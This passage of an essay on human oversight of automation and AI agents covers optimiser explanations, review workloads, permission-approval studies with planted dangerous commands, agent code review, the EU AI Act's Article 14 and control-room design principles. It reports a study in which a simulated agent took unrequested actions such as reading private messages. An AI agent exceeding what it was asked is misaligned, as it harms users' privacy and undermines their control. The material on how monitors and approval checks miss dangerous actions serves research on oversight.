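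The supervisor has to notice the problem, though, and she can't see from the plan that a constraint is missing. When the scheduling agent described earlier stopped requiring a start time for McCoppin school, every schedule it produced satisfied the remaining rules.

### Explanations that help find errors

A supervisor can't recheck every number, so she needs to know which ones matter. One guide is whether a constraint is *binding*, meaning that the plan meets it with nothing to spare. If the drone could carry fractions of items, its weight limit would be binding, and each extra unit of capacity would be worth 5. Whole items behave differently:

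| Weight limit | Best value with fractions | Best value with whole items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 105 | 90 |
| 11 | 110 | 90 |
| 12 | 115 | 100 |
| 13 | 120 | 120 |

Loading D and B leaves 3 units of capacity unused, so a list of binding constraints would omit the weight limit, even though that limit keeps C off the drone. A supervisor who learns that one more unit of capacity would add no value may not think to ask about three more, which would add 30.

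She can also ask why the plan leaves something out. To answer "why not C?", the software solves the problem again with C required and compares the results. The best load with C is C and D, worth 80, so including C means giving up B and losing 10. If the other figures are right, an error in C's value matters only if C is actually worth more than 40. Even without knowing C's exact value, she may well know whether it is closer to 30 or 60.

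*Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (2023) applies this idea to people who share a storage space. One explanation in its user study showed that storing a person's bed, valued at 4, would mean removing seven other items with a combined value of 17. The study also measured a trade-off between explanation length and the quality of the alternative plan. Short explanations could therefore mislead. For example, comparing D and B with a load of C alone would be simple, but it would make the loss from loading C appear to be 60 instead of 10.

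Other methods train a second model to imitate the optimiser and describe its choices. The University of Surrey's *We trust AI with life and death decisions* reports that Wolfgang Garn did this for knapsack problems, to show which constraints mattered and why some options were excluded. One sample explanation for a delivery drone is that battery limits "were prioritised over delivery value". If the battery limit is a constraint, the optimiser never weighed it against value, and this wording might lead a supervisor to think, wrongly, that she could change the balance.

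An imitation can also make inconsistent predictions, such as a total value that does not match the predicted items. *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization* (2025) tests a method designed to keep such predictions consistent, using 40 knapsack problems with 25 items each.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between stories that merely rationalise a result and explanations that provide testable evidence. "Including C costs 10" is testable, because anyone who doubts it can look for a better load that contains C. But none of these explanations can reveal that D and B are dangerous together if nobody put that rule in the model.

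### When proposals arrive faster than people can review them

Even an easy check takes time. Suppose software makes 120 proposals an hour and a proper review takes three minutes. One person working without a break can review 20 an hour, or a sixth of them. If every proposal must wait for her review, the queue grows by 100 an hour. After an eight-hour shift, she would need another 40 hours to clear it.

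She could instead look at every proposal for 30 seconds. If a full review catches every error, fully reviewing a random sixth of the proposals catches about a sixth of the errors, so quick looks are better only if they catch more than that. They may do so for loads that are obviously too heavy, but probably not for wrong values of B.

Choosing which proposals to review can help much more. If an automatic filter selects 20 proposals an hour that include 80% of the bad ones, fully reviewing those 20 would catch 80% of errors instead of 17%. The reviewer then depends on the filter and, as with the transformers that stayed closed, has to check a sample of the proposals it did not select to learn which errors it misses.

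Random samples stop few individual errors, but they are useful for estimating how common errors are. If 1% of proposals are bad, the 160 reviews in one shift have a 20% chance of finding none. After five shifts, the chance of still having found none is about 1 in 3,000. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of work *systemic oversight*, in which people monitor results across many decisions and then retrain or redesign the system. It avoids checking each output in real time, but it comes too late to prevent the harm that earlier outputs have already done.

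### How people approve the actions of AI agents

A knapsack plan has a stated objective and constraints, from which a supervisor can calculate a limit like 105. A user often gives an AI agent only a request in ordinary words, which doesn't allow such a calculation. Automatic tests can show that a program works in the cases they cover, but not that the user wanted the agent to delete a folder. The user has to compare each of the agent's actions with her own intentions.

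Mitchell and colleagues argue that current designs make it unnecessarily hard for a user to judge an agent's requests. She has to supervise the agent while doing her own work. To judge a request properly, she needs to know the agent's plan, what it has already done and what the next action could cause. That information is scattered across reasoning text, tool calls and exchanges between components, and it appears faster than she can read it. The written reasoning also may not reflect what drove the agent's actions. In their view, developers have designed these displays around the agent's processing rather than what a person needs to understand.

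Users' own accounts suggest that many do not try to read everything. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Among these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. But 76.6% looked more closely at riskier requests, such as those to write or delete files or to gain extra system privileges.

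Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure doesn't by itself prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent shows them before starting work, so they evidently read some of what they are shown. A plan may be easier to judge than an isolated command, although people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

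To find out whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise. At one point in each session, the firm replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

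Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result because it was making the classifier the default. The testers may also have been less careful than real users, since they worked in an artificial environment and had no files of their own to lose. That doesn't explain the decline within sessions as well, because the environment was artificial from the start.

People outside the software industry did better in a different kind of test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

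| Arrangement | Unrequested actions blocked | Permission requests per person |
|---|---|---|
| The user decides on every action | 59.6% | 18 |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the user | 53.9% | 10 |
| The user sets rules in advance for four kinds of action | 39.6% | 10.9 |

People can write rules in advance while they are fresh, but these rules do not always spare them repeated decisions. In Yan's study, participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Most of the unrequested actions therefore came back to them for a decision, and they approved two-thirds of those. Participants felt about equally in control under all three arrangements, although the level of protection differed. Yan added some participants to the group with advance rules after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison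 is not fully randomised.

People sometimes welcome an action they did not request. Among the people who decided on every action, 30 of 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would appreciate. They approved 32% of the other unrequested actions. More worryingly, 12 of the 34 let the agent read private messages it did not need.

### How people review agents' code

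Programmers usually submit changes to shared software as *pull requests*, which a colleague can review before anyone adds them to the main version. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first tenth of reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

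The reviewers may have become careless, or the agents may have improved. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues favour habituation because people who approved more also commented less. But better code would also need fewer comments, and the study did not measure code quality directly. Even at the end, these reviewers approved fewer than half of the agents' submissions at each review.

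Changes that nobody reviews may be a bigger gap. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61.4% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, and many of the others had reviews only from other agents. People recorded reviews on about 16%. Some may have read the code without leaving a comment, so the share that people checked is probably higher.

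Other data suggest that projects choose which changes to leave unreviewed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in projects that accept some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. People were also reviewing a growing share of agents' changes. If reviewers have time for only some changes, it is sensible to put bug fixes ahead of tests, although weak tests can later let bad code through.

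*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than pull requests from humans, and suggests that reviewers engage more actively with the agents' work. But more comments may not reflect more human attention, because agents wrote 72% of the review comments counted in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*.

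### Whether people will adapt or machines should do the checking

Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change.

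There is some evidence that supervisors adapt how they oversee agents. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, who rarely watched agents work. Many set limits beforehand, agreed on a plan with the agent and divided the work into small pieces they could test separately. One read every line of code meant for serious use, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

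These developers changed the task so that they could check it, much as Bainbridge recommended. Checking still took effort, because they found code they had not written slow to understand and had to review it again each time the agent fixed something. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same large technology company. The researchers also chose experienced users, so less experienced people may find checking harder.

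Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and records will solve the problem, but they point out that explanations can be wrong and that a tired person may not read them. They also reject the view that better-behaved AI will make oversight unnecessary, because that view relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

Anthropic accepts much of the diagnosis but draws a different conclusion. Since August 2026, its coding agent has by default sent actions to the classifier instead of asking the user about each one. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, argues that human review becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic also found that, among real sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier included serious harmful actions that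 the user had not explicitly requested. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The classifier solves the problem of speed, but someone still has to check the classifier. Watching all its decisions would be as impossible as reviewing every request, but a small team can test it for all users by planting known dangerous commands and counting how many it blocks. This test covers only the kinds of danger the team thinks of. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves, so they have fewer requests to read, each with more at stake.

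### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, to reduce the risks that technical safeguards leave behind. Mitchell and colleagues summarise the abilities overseers must have, which include monitoring for anomalies, interpreting outputs, staying alert to automation bias, and intervening to override, reverse or disregard the system's outputs. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its use, so a coding agent does not fall under Article 14 just because it acts by itself.

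The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through an amending law that took effect on 27 July. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into other products, according to Leaseurope, a European leasing association.

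Critics say that such rules take human ability for granted. Dhanorkar and colleagues object that governance frameworks assume oversight is feasible without examining what it involves in practice. Mitchell and colleagues similarly find little in them about whether a person can realistically meet the requirements at each decision. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight may sometimes be humanly impossible, and that a poor arrangement can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Yan's participants felt equally in control whether they blocked 60% or 40% of unrequested actions, which shows how easily that illusion could arise.

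The criticism is strongest if regulators accept an override button and a trained employee as proof of compliance. But Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, and regulators could treat that as a test of the system's design. A system that sends 120 proposals an hour to one reviewer would then fail unless its provider slowed it down, supplied proofs she could check quickly or limited what it could do without her. To apply this test, regulators would need evidence of how many errors overseers catch under working conditions. One way to collect it is Anthropic's method of planting a dangerous request and recording the response.

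## Design principles and the evidence for them

Planting dangerous requests can show a regulator that oversight is failing, but it doesn't show designers what to build instead. Researchers have proposed design principles since at least the 1980s, many of them based on accidents and expert analysis rather than tests with working operators. Mussi and colleagues say there is still no general "cookbook" for designing the interaction between people and automation.

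### Making failure obvious

Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously". She advised designers not to copy *graceful degradation*, the human tendency to get worse gradually instead of stopping, because a gradual decline is harder for a supervisor to notice. FirstEnergy's operators did not notice that their alarms had stopped, because a working alarm system is also silent when the grid is healthy.

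A silent stop is fairly easy to prevent with a *heartbeat*, a signal that a working system sends at regular intervals. If FirstEnergy's alarm software had sent a heartbeat every minute, and the screen had turned red after two minutes without one, the operators would have known about the fault more than an hour earlier. The signal has to pass through the same program that processes the alarms, because a frozen program can still appear to be running.

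It is harder to show that automation is still working but close to its limit. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) give the example of an autopilot that compensates for ice on a wing. The crew may learn of the problem only when the autopilot can no longer compensate. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, which tends to sound too early or too late.

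The leaking tank from an earlier section shows why. Suppose the valve is normally 40% open, and the leak makes it open a further 5 percentage points a minute, so it reaches its limit after 12 minutes. An alarm at 90% leaves the operator two minutes, while one at 50% leaves her ten but also sounds whenever demand rises slightly. A better display would divide the valve's remaining range by the rate at which it is opening. At 60% and still opening at the same rate, it would show eight minutes left, but if the valve were steady at 60%, it would show no warning.

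The support for making failures obvious comes from accidents and argument. Air France 447 also shows that the principle is incomplete, because it was obvious that the autopilot had disconnected but not why.

### Visible intentions and the power to redirect

Designers can reduce automation surprises by meeting two basic requirements that Christoffersen and Woods (2002) proposed in *How to make automated systems team players*. *Observability* means people can see what the machine is doing and is about to do, and *directability* means they can easily change its course when they see a need.

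Klein and colleagues expanded these ideas into ten challenges, based on how people work together. They call the usually unspoken agreement between team members the *Basic Compact*. Each member agrees to work towards shared goals, sometimes putting these ahead of their own, and to warn the others before dropping out. The examples in the table apply the challenges to train rescheduling.

| Challenge | What rescheduling software might do |
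|---|---|
| Keep to the Basic Compact | Warn the dispatcher before it stops managing a junction |
| Model the other participants | Detect that she has fallen behind |
| Be predictable | Treat similar delays in similar ways |
| Be directable | Accept a new priority while it is working |
| Reveal status and intentions | Show which trains it will hold next |
| Interpret signals | Register that she has stopped answering proposals |
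| Negotiate goals | Offer to relax punctuality when a line closes |
| Plan collaboratively | Treat its timetable as a draft |
| Manage attention | Put one urgent conflict ahead of 40 minor changes |
| Control the cost of coordination | Avoid asking for data it already has |

Klein and colleagues doubted that any automation foreseeable at the time could take part in such an agreement as fully as a person. Software has since made progress on some of the challenges. For example, the conversational scheduling agents described earlier let users revise their aims after seeing a timetable.

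The challenges come from expert analysis and observation. During one Army exercise, a critical event appeared on a large shared display, and the brigade commander called a staff member to make sure the staff member had seen it. The commander could not tell from the display who had noticed the event.

### Coactive design and a robot competition

Engineers cannot build directly from advice such as "be a team player". *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers a method for turning such advice into requirements. The designer divides a task into small steps and records whether the person and the machine can each do a step alone, do it unreliably or only help with it. The designer then chooses which kinds of help to support and works out what each partner must be able to observe, predict and direct.

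A robot that avoids obstacles well sometimes cannot tell whether it could drive over one. An operator can help if she can see the obstacle, if the robot reliably asks her before going on, and if her answer changes what the robot does. An earlier system met all three requirements by sending the operator a picture with a yes-or-no question.

Johnson's team used the method in a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Operators controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. The robot had to walk over rough ground, drive a car and connect a hose.

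The team first recorded a script for grasping the hose and replayed it automatically. This often failed, because the robot could not tell whether it had grasped the hose and the operator had no chance to check. Playing the script one step at a time let her check, but after a failure she had to start again. In the final version, she could also change, repeat or skip steps. The team ran 50 scripts in its five attempts at the hose task, and half of the scripts ran without intervention. Eight did not achieve their purpose, but the team recovered each time.

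The team won with 52 of 60 points, and the runner-up scored 39. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the method, because the 26 teams also differed in their programmers, their walking software and much else. How the operator worked is more informative. She used a simplified on-screen arm for 99% of arm commands and controlled individual joints for the other 1%. Without those joint commands, three of the five hose attempts would have failed. Removing rarely used controls to tidy the screen would therefore have removed the ones the team needed most when something went wrong.

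### Fourteen heuristics

Jalaeian and colleagues condensed this kind of research into 14 *heuristics*, short rules a designer can check a product against. They grouped the rules by the function each supports.

| Function | What the heuristics ask for |
|---|---|
| Detecting events | Signals that people can tell apart; data arranged so that patterns stand out |
| Making sense of them | Displays that match the complexity of the situation; data shown with past, expected and related values |
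| Adapting | As little interruption as the situation allows; full human control when wanted; freedom to do more or less of the work |
| Shifting perspective | Overview and detail together; easy movement between views |
| Coordinating | An account of how the machine generally decides; an explanation of the present decision; clear modes; predictable behaviour; signs that the machine has misread the world |

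The last rule is the hardest to follow, because a machine cannot reliably detect that its own model is wrong. The remedy is to show its output next to information that might contradict it. For example, a hospital monitor may repeatedly sound a low-heart-rate alarm for a marathon runner. If the screen also shows the patient's normal resting rate, a nurse can see that the alarm limit is too high for this patient.

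The researchers drew up a list of requirements from 120 articles, then revised it after eight practitioners used it to evaluate five designs. Thirteen other practitioners, with one to 25 years' experience, each rated two technologies against the revised list and commented on its wording, which led to another revision. This process tested whether designers could understand and apply the requirements, but not whether operators perform better with products that meet them. Jalaeian and colleagues say that tests of operator performance are still needed.

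### Showing every safe action

An operator who receives a single recommendation may be unable to check it, or may reject it because she would have solved the problem differently. A *solution-space display* instead shows her all the actions that meet the constraints and leaves the choice to her.

For air traffic, the software needs to calculate how close two aircraft will come. If **r** is the position of the second aircraft relative to the first, and **v** is the velocity of the first relative to the second, the closest distance is

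d = |**r** × **v**| / |**v**|

In the example from the section on authority, two airliners at the same height are heading for the same point on tracks that cross at right angles. The first is 64 nautical miles away, flying at 8 miles a minute, and the second is 60 miles away, flying at 7.5. If the first keeps its heading and flies at s miles a minute, the formula becomes

d = |480 − 60s| / √(s² + 7.5²)

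The table also includes some turns at the original speed, assuming that the second aircraft is coming from the left and that turns take effect at once.

| Instruction to the first aircraft | Closest distance (nautical miles) |
|---|---|
| Continue as now | 0 |
| Slow to 7.5 miles a minute | 2.8 |
| Slow to 7 miles a minute | 5.8 |
| Turn 5° left | 4.1 |
| Turn 7° left | 5.7 |
| Turn 7° right | 5.7 |

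The display draws a ring around the selected aircraft that contains every heading and speed it can fly. For each nearby aircraft, it shades a triangle of headings and speeds that would bring the two within 5 miles of each other. The controller drags the end of the selected aircraft's speed arrow out of the shaded area. She might turn the aircraft left to pass behind the other one or right to pass in front, and the display doesn't recommend either.

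The diagram depends on accurate data. If the second aircraft's reported position lags 7.5 miles behind its true one, the display will predict a gap of 5.5 miles on the present course, although the two are due to collide. The triangle will also point slightly away from the aircraft's position on radar, which an attentive controller might notice, but here the mismatch is only about 3°. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, calculate that people can no longer see such an error when the aircraft are more than about 50 miles apart, and these two are 88 miles apart.

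Borst and colleagues tested whether people could find errors of this kind. Sixteen students and staff at a Dutch university supervised software that gave advice and carried it out after 30 seconds unless they rejected it. All had the solution-space diagram, and half could also click a triangle to highlight the aircraft that caused it, or point at an aircraft to highlight its triangle.

In complex traffic, the group with highlighting was better at diagnosing the faulty data, but this did not reliably lead to better decisions. That group also rejected more of the wrong advice, but the difference was not statistically significant, and both groups often accepted wrong advice. Some participants accepted it on purpose, because responding to the advice let them control the aircraft by hand. The added information also had a drawback in simpler traffic with a fault, where the group with highlighting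 inspected more diagrams and took longer to respond.

*Design and Evaluation of a Visual Interface* (Bakker, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes work with the Dutch air traffic control organisation on a display for the busy airspace south of Amsterdam. Controllers there have to merge arriving aircraft and bring them down to a set height before handing them over. The display draws an arc at the last place where an aircraft can start its descent. An aircraft that has to lose 14,000 feet at 300 feet per mile must start about 47 miles before the handover point. If it crosses the arc too high, the arc turns amber and the controller has to lengthen its route.

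Two professional controllers liked the display but worried about clutter. In a simulator experiment, when eight semi-professional controllers used the display, more aircraft kept to the height limits and the controllers gave fewer instructions in complex traffic. The researchers had told the participants to rely on the display instead of their experience, so the result shows that the display can help people who use it, but not how much working controllers would choose to use it.

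### Delegating through named plays

During a disruption, a dispatcher may not have time to instruct each train, but may not want to hand the whole problem to software. A *play* is a procedure set up beforehand for people and software to follow. As in American football, calling its name starts several coordinated actions.

A rail company might define a play called "shuttle", in which trains run back and forth on each side of a blocked section. The dispatcher calls the play and chooses the turning points, the trains and the finishing time. The software works out the individual movements, and the dispatcher can change any of them. She can predict roughly what will happen because she has practised the play.

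Parasuraman and colleagues reported in 2005 that people in laboratory games with simulated robots did better when they could use both plays and direct control, although their workload rose slightly. The editable scripts in the robot competition worked similarly, and the team needed to interrupt half of them.

Someone has to write and rehearse the plays, and a new kind of disruption may not fit any of them. A software update can also change what a play does without changing its name. The dispatcher would then be confident in an outdated prediction, which could lead to an automation surprise.

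### Asking for the operator's judgement first

Asking operators to record their own answer before they see the machine's is meant to prevent two problems. People who see the machine's answer first may accept it without much thought, and, as Bainbridge pointed out, people who follow advice get no practice in working out what to do.

The medical experiments described earlier suggest that answering before seeing an AI's advice gives people only limited protection from its errors. The physicians who used CORA answered each question first, but when their initial answer was right, CORA's errors still misled them about a third of the time. In another trial, physicians benefited from AI whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own.

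The recorded answers may be more valuable than the pause for thought. They show how often the operator and the machine are each right when they disagree, which is the information needed to write a rule for combining their judgments. Over several years, they would also show whether the operator's own judgment was getting worse.

The main drawback of asking operators for their own judgment before they see the software's choice is the time it takes. If judging a case alone takes four minutes, an operator with 20 cases an hour could not do it every time. Asking for her judgment in a random one in ten cases would add an average of 24 seconds per case and still produce a useful record. A rail dispatcher could not draw up a whole timetable for comparison, but she could say which of two trains should go first.

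### Regular practice by hand

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, which would maintain their skill and their knowledge of the process's current state. Where that would be absurd or dangerous, she wanted simulator practice instead. A simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators can learn fast, accurate reactions only on a realistic one.

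The tests of Boeing 747 pilots suggest that similar operators need to practise navigation and fault diagnosis more than steering. For them, half an hour of steering in calm conditions would exercise the skill that least needs practice, and repeating a few familiar faults may not help much either. The study did not assign pilots to different amounts of practice, so it cannot show how much is enough.

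### A fallback when nobody can react in time

No amount of practice helps if a failure does its damage before anyone can respond. A human fallback is possible only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until harm

Bainbridge's advice on handling failures depends on how much time there is. If shutting the process down is simple and cheap, it should happen automatically. If the response can safely wait several minutes, a person can diagnose the fault and shut the process down by hand. For slightly faster failures, well-rehearsed responses may gain some time. When harm would follow within seconds, as in some reactor failures, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary whatever it costs, and that the plant should not be built if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

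An aircraft can't shut down in flight, so air traffic control builds the fallback into the plan. According to Carvell and colleagues, trainee controllers at NATS learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. Suppose one aircraft has to climb through the height of another that will probably have passed by then. A controller who *ensures* separation first clears the climbing aircraft to 1,000 feet below the other, and lets it continue only once the way is clear. If her radio fails before then, the two remain safely apart. However, the climbing aircraft may have to level off on the way up, which is less efficient.

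### Granting authority in stages

A company can give new software more authority in stages, as it proves reliable. If the company grants full authority at once, it may discover the software's faults through accidents.

| Stage | What the software does | What the company can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Records recommendations that operators do not see | How its choices compare with theirs | How operators will react to its advice |
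| Advice | Shows its recommendations | Whether operators catch its errors | How it performs without a check |
| Limited action | Carries out easily reversed decisions within fixed limits | Whether operators notice problems and take over | How it handles cases outside the limits |

Silent running, in which operators cannot see the software's advice, offers the cleanest comparison because neither side influences the other. Once operators can see the advice, their agreement with it may reflect automation bias. But disagreement during silent running does not show which plan was better, and the result of a plan that was not carried out cannot be observed. Experts would have to review a sample of disagreements, preferably without knowing which plan came from the software.

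Each stage also has to last long enough to show that serious errors are rare. If software makes n independent decisions without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/n, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. After 1,000 decisions without a serious error, it might still make one in every 333 decisions. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 decisions without a serious error, in conditions like those the software will face later. An update that changes the software's behaviour makes some of that evidence obsolete, although engineers can test the new version on recorded cases.

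GridOptions, the tool for grid operators, currently only gives advice. Mussi and colleagues describe a range of automation for dividing airspace into sectors, from recommendations, through action with human consent, to full automation, where people can revise decisions only afterwards.

Operators also have to be ready for each stage. Gaube and colleagues list three ways oversight can reduce harm, in order of difficulty: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and relying on it only when it is right. A company could plant errors during the advice stage to measure how well operators detect them before it allowed any automatic action.

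### Two AI agents and the trainee controllers' exercises

Before silent running begins, developers can test software in a simulator, but they must first decide what counts as good performance. In a January 2026 paper, Carvell and colleagues, from NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, used the standard for human controllers. They based their assessment on NATS's five-month basic course for new controllers, which follows the UK regulator's requirements.

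The researchers rebuilt the course's exercises in their own simulator. Software agents could practise on about 30 of these, while the final assessment exercises stayed hidden. Instructors watched three half-hour runs for each agent. They graded safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and explained their grades in writing. A certified assessor then read the reports and judged each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory. To pass, an agent had to be satisfactory in all four. The researchers left out radio communication and "human factors", such as resilience after a mistake.

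The two agents were still prototypes. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from training materials and expert interviews. Falcon is the optimiser mentioned earlier.

| Agent and date of test | Skills judged satisfactory | Skills judged unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

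Neither agent passed. Both failed on safety because they did not always *ensure* separation, although the assessors' comments record no case in which either agent let aircraft get too close. Hawk's assessor noted six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction. Both agents would have received full marks on a test that only counted aircraft coming within 5 miles of each other.

After the first round, the developers also used the written comments to make Hawk detect conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner. The second round apparently used the same three exercises, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other traffic.

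To test whether instructors agreed, the researchers had at least seven grade each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.64. Both values were far above chance, and instructors were about as consistent in grading agents as in grading trainees. Still, the agreement was moderate, and one instructor's grade for a single run would be weak grounds for granting authority.

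Passing this assessment would not qualify an agent to control real traffic, since people who complete the basic course need further training. A few exercises may be weaker evidence of ability for software than for a person. An instructor who sees a trainee resolve one crossing conflict well can reasonably expect her to manage a similar one, but software may fail on a small variation. The agents also worked alone, so the results don't show how well a controller could supervise them.

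### What each principle rests on

The studies discussed here differ in how directly they test each principle, and in who took part.

| Principle | Failure it addresses | Main basis | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious failure | Operators do not notice that automation has stopped | Accidents and expert argument | No direct test |
| Visible, redirectable automation | Automation surprises | Expert analysis; Johnson and colleagues' competition entry | One robotics team |
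| The 14 heuristics | Displays that support teamwork poorly | Literature review and trial evaluations | 21 design and human factors practitioners |
| Solution-space displays | Advice that operators cannot check | Simulator experiments by Borst and colleagues and Bakker and colleagues | 16 students and staff; 8 semi-professional controllers |
| Named plays | Too many detailed instructions | Laboratory games; similar scripts in the robot competition | Laboratory participants; one robotics team |
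| Judgement first | Uncritical acceptance of advice | Medical experiments, mostly indirect | Physicians |
| Manual practice | Loss of skill | Expert argument; an indirect flight simulator study | 16 airline pilots |
| Automatic fallback | Too little time to react | Engineering argument | No direct test |
| Staged authority | Authority granted too early | Statistical reasoning; the assessment by Carvell and colleagues | Instructors, as judges |

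The experiments with physicians and pilots used working professionals but were not designed to test these principles in a control room. The solution-space displays have the most direct experimental support, although none of it comes from professional controllers handling live traffic. A principle can be sound without an experiment to support it; for example, we already know that a person can't respond to a failure that is over in two seconds. Trials matter more for principles such as judgement first, which may sound plausible but achieve little, because their benefit depends on how people behave.

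### Where the principles conflict

Making more information visible can increase workload. The professional controllers who saw the Amsterdam display worried about clutter, and in the experiment by Borst and colleagues, the participants with highlighting spent more effort inspecting diagrams. The Amsterdam display deals with this partly by showing some elements only when the controller selects an aircraft. But hidden information helps only someone who knows when to look for it, as the blackout in Ohio showed. Bainbridge also warned that if a display makes a process so easy to understand that operators barely have to think, they may learn less about it and be less prepared when the display fails.

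Manual practice reduces efficiency, although the loss may be small. If a dispatcher's own plans cause 4% more delay than the software's, half an hour of manual work in an eight-hour shift adds 0.25% to total delay, assuming that traffic is even. The risk of a serious mistake during practice is a greater concern than the average delay. Scheduling practice for quiet periods reduces that risk, but also makes the practice less like an emergency.

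Software that adapts to its operator may become harder to predict. Klein and colleagues noted that people may be reluctant to adjust to a system that is adjusting to them. A play partly avoids this problem because its general form stays fixed while the operator changes the details.

Of these principles, human control and automatic fallback conflict most directly. Jalaeian and colleagues hold that people must be able to take full control, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of what happens when they cannot. But if an operator can cancel an automatic shutdown in the first second, the shutdown may fail when it is most needed. A designer can let the automatic response act alone until a person can make an informed decision, and then return control. This works for a reactor that becomes safer once it shuts down, but it would not have worked for MCAS, the automatic system on the 737 MAX, because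 its first action could endanger the aircraft. The designer therefore also has to make sure that the automatic response is safe when its sensors are wrong.
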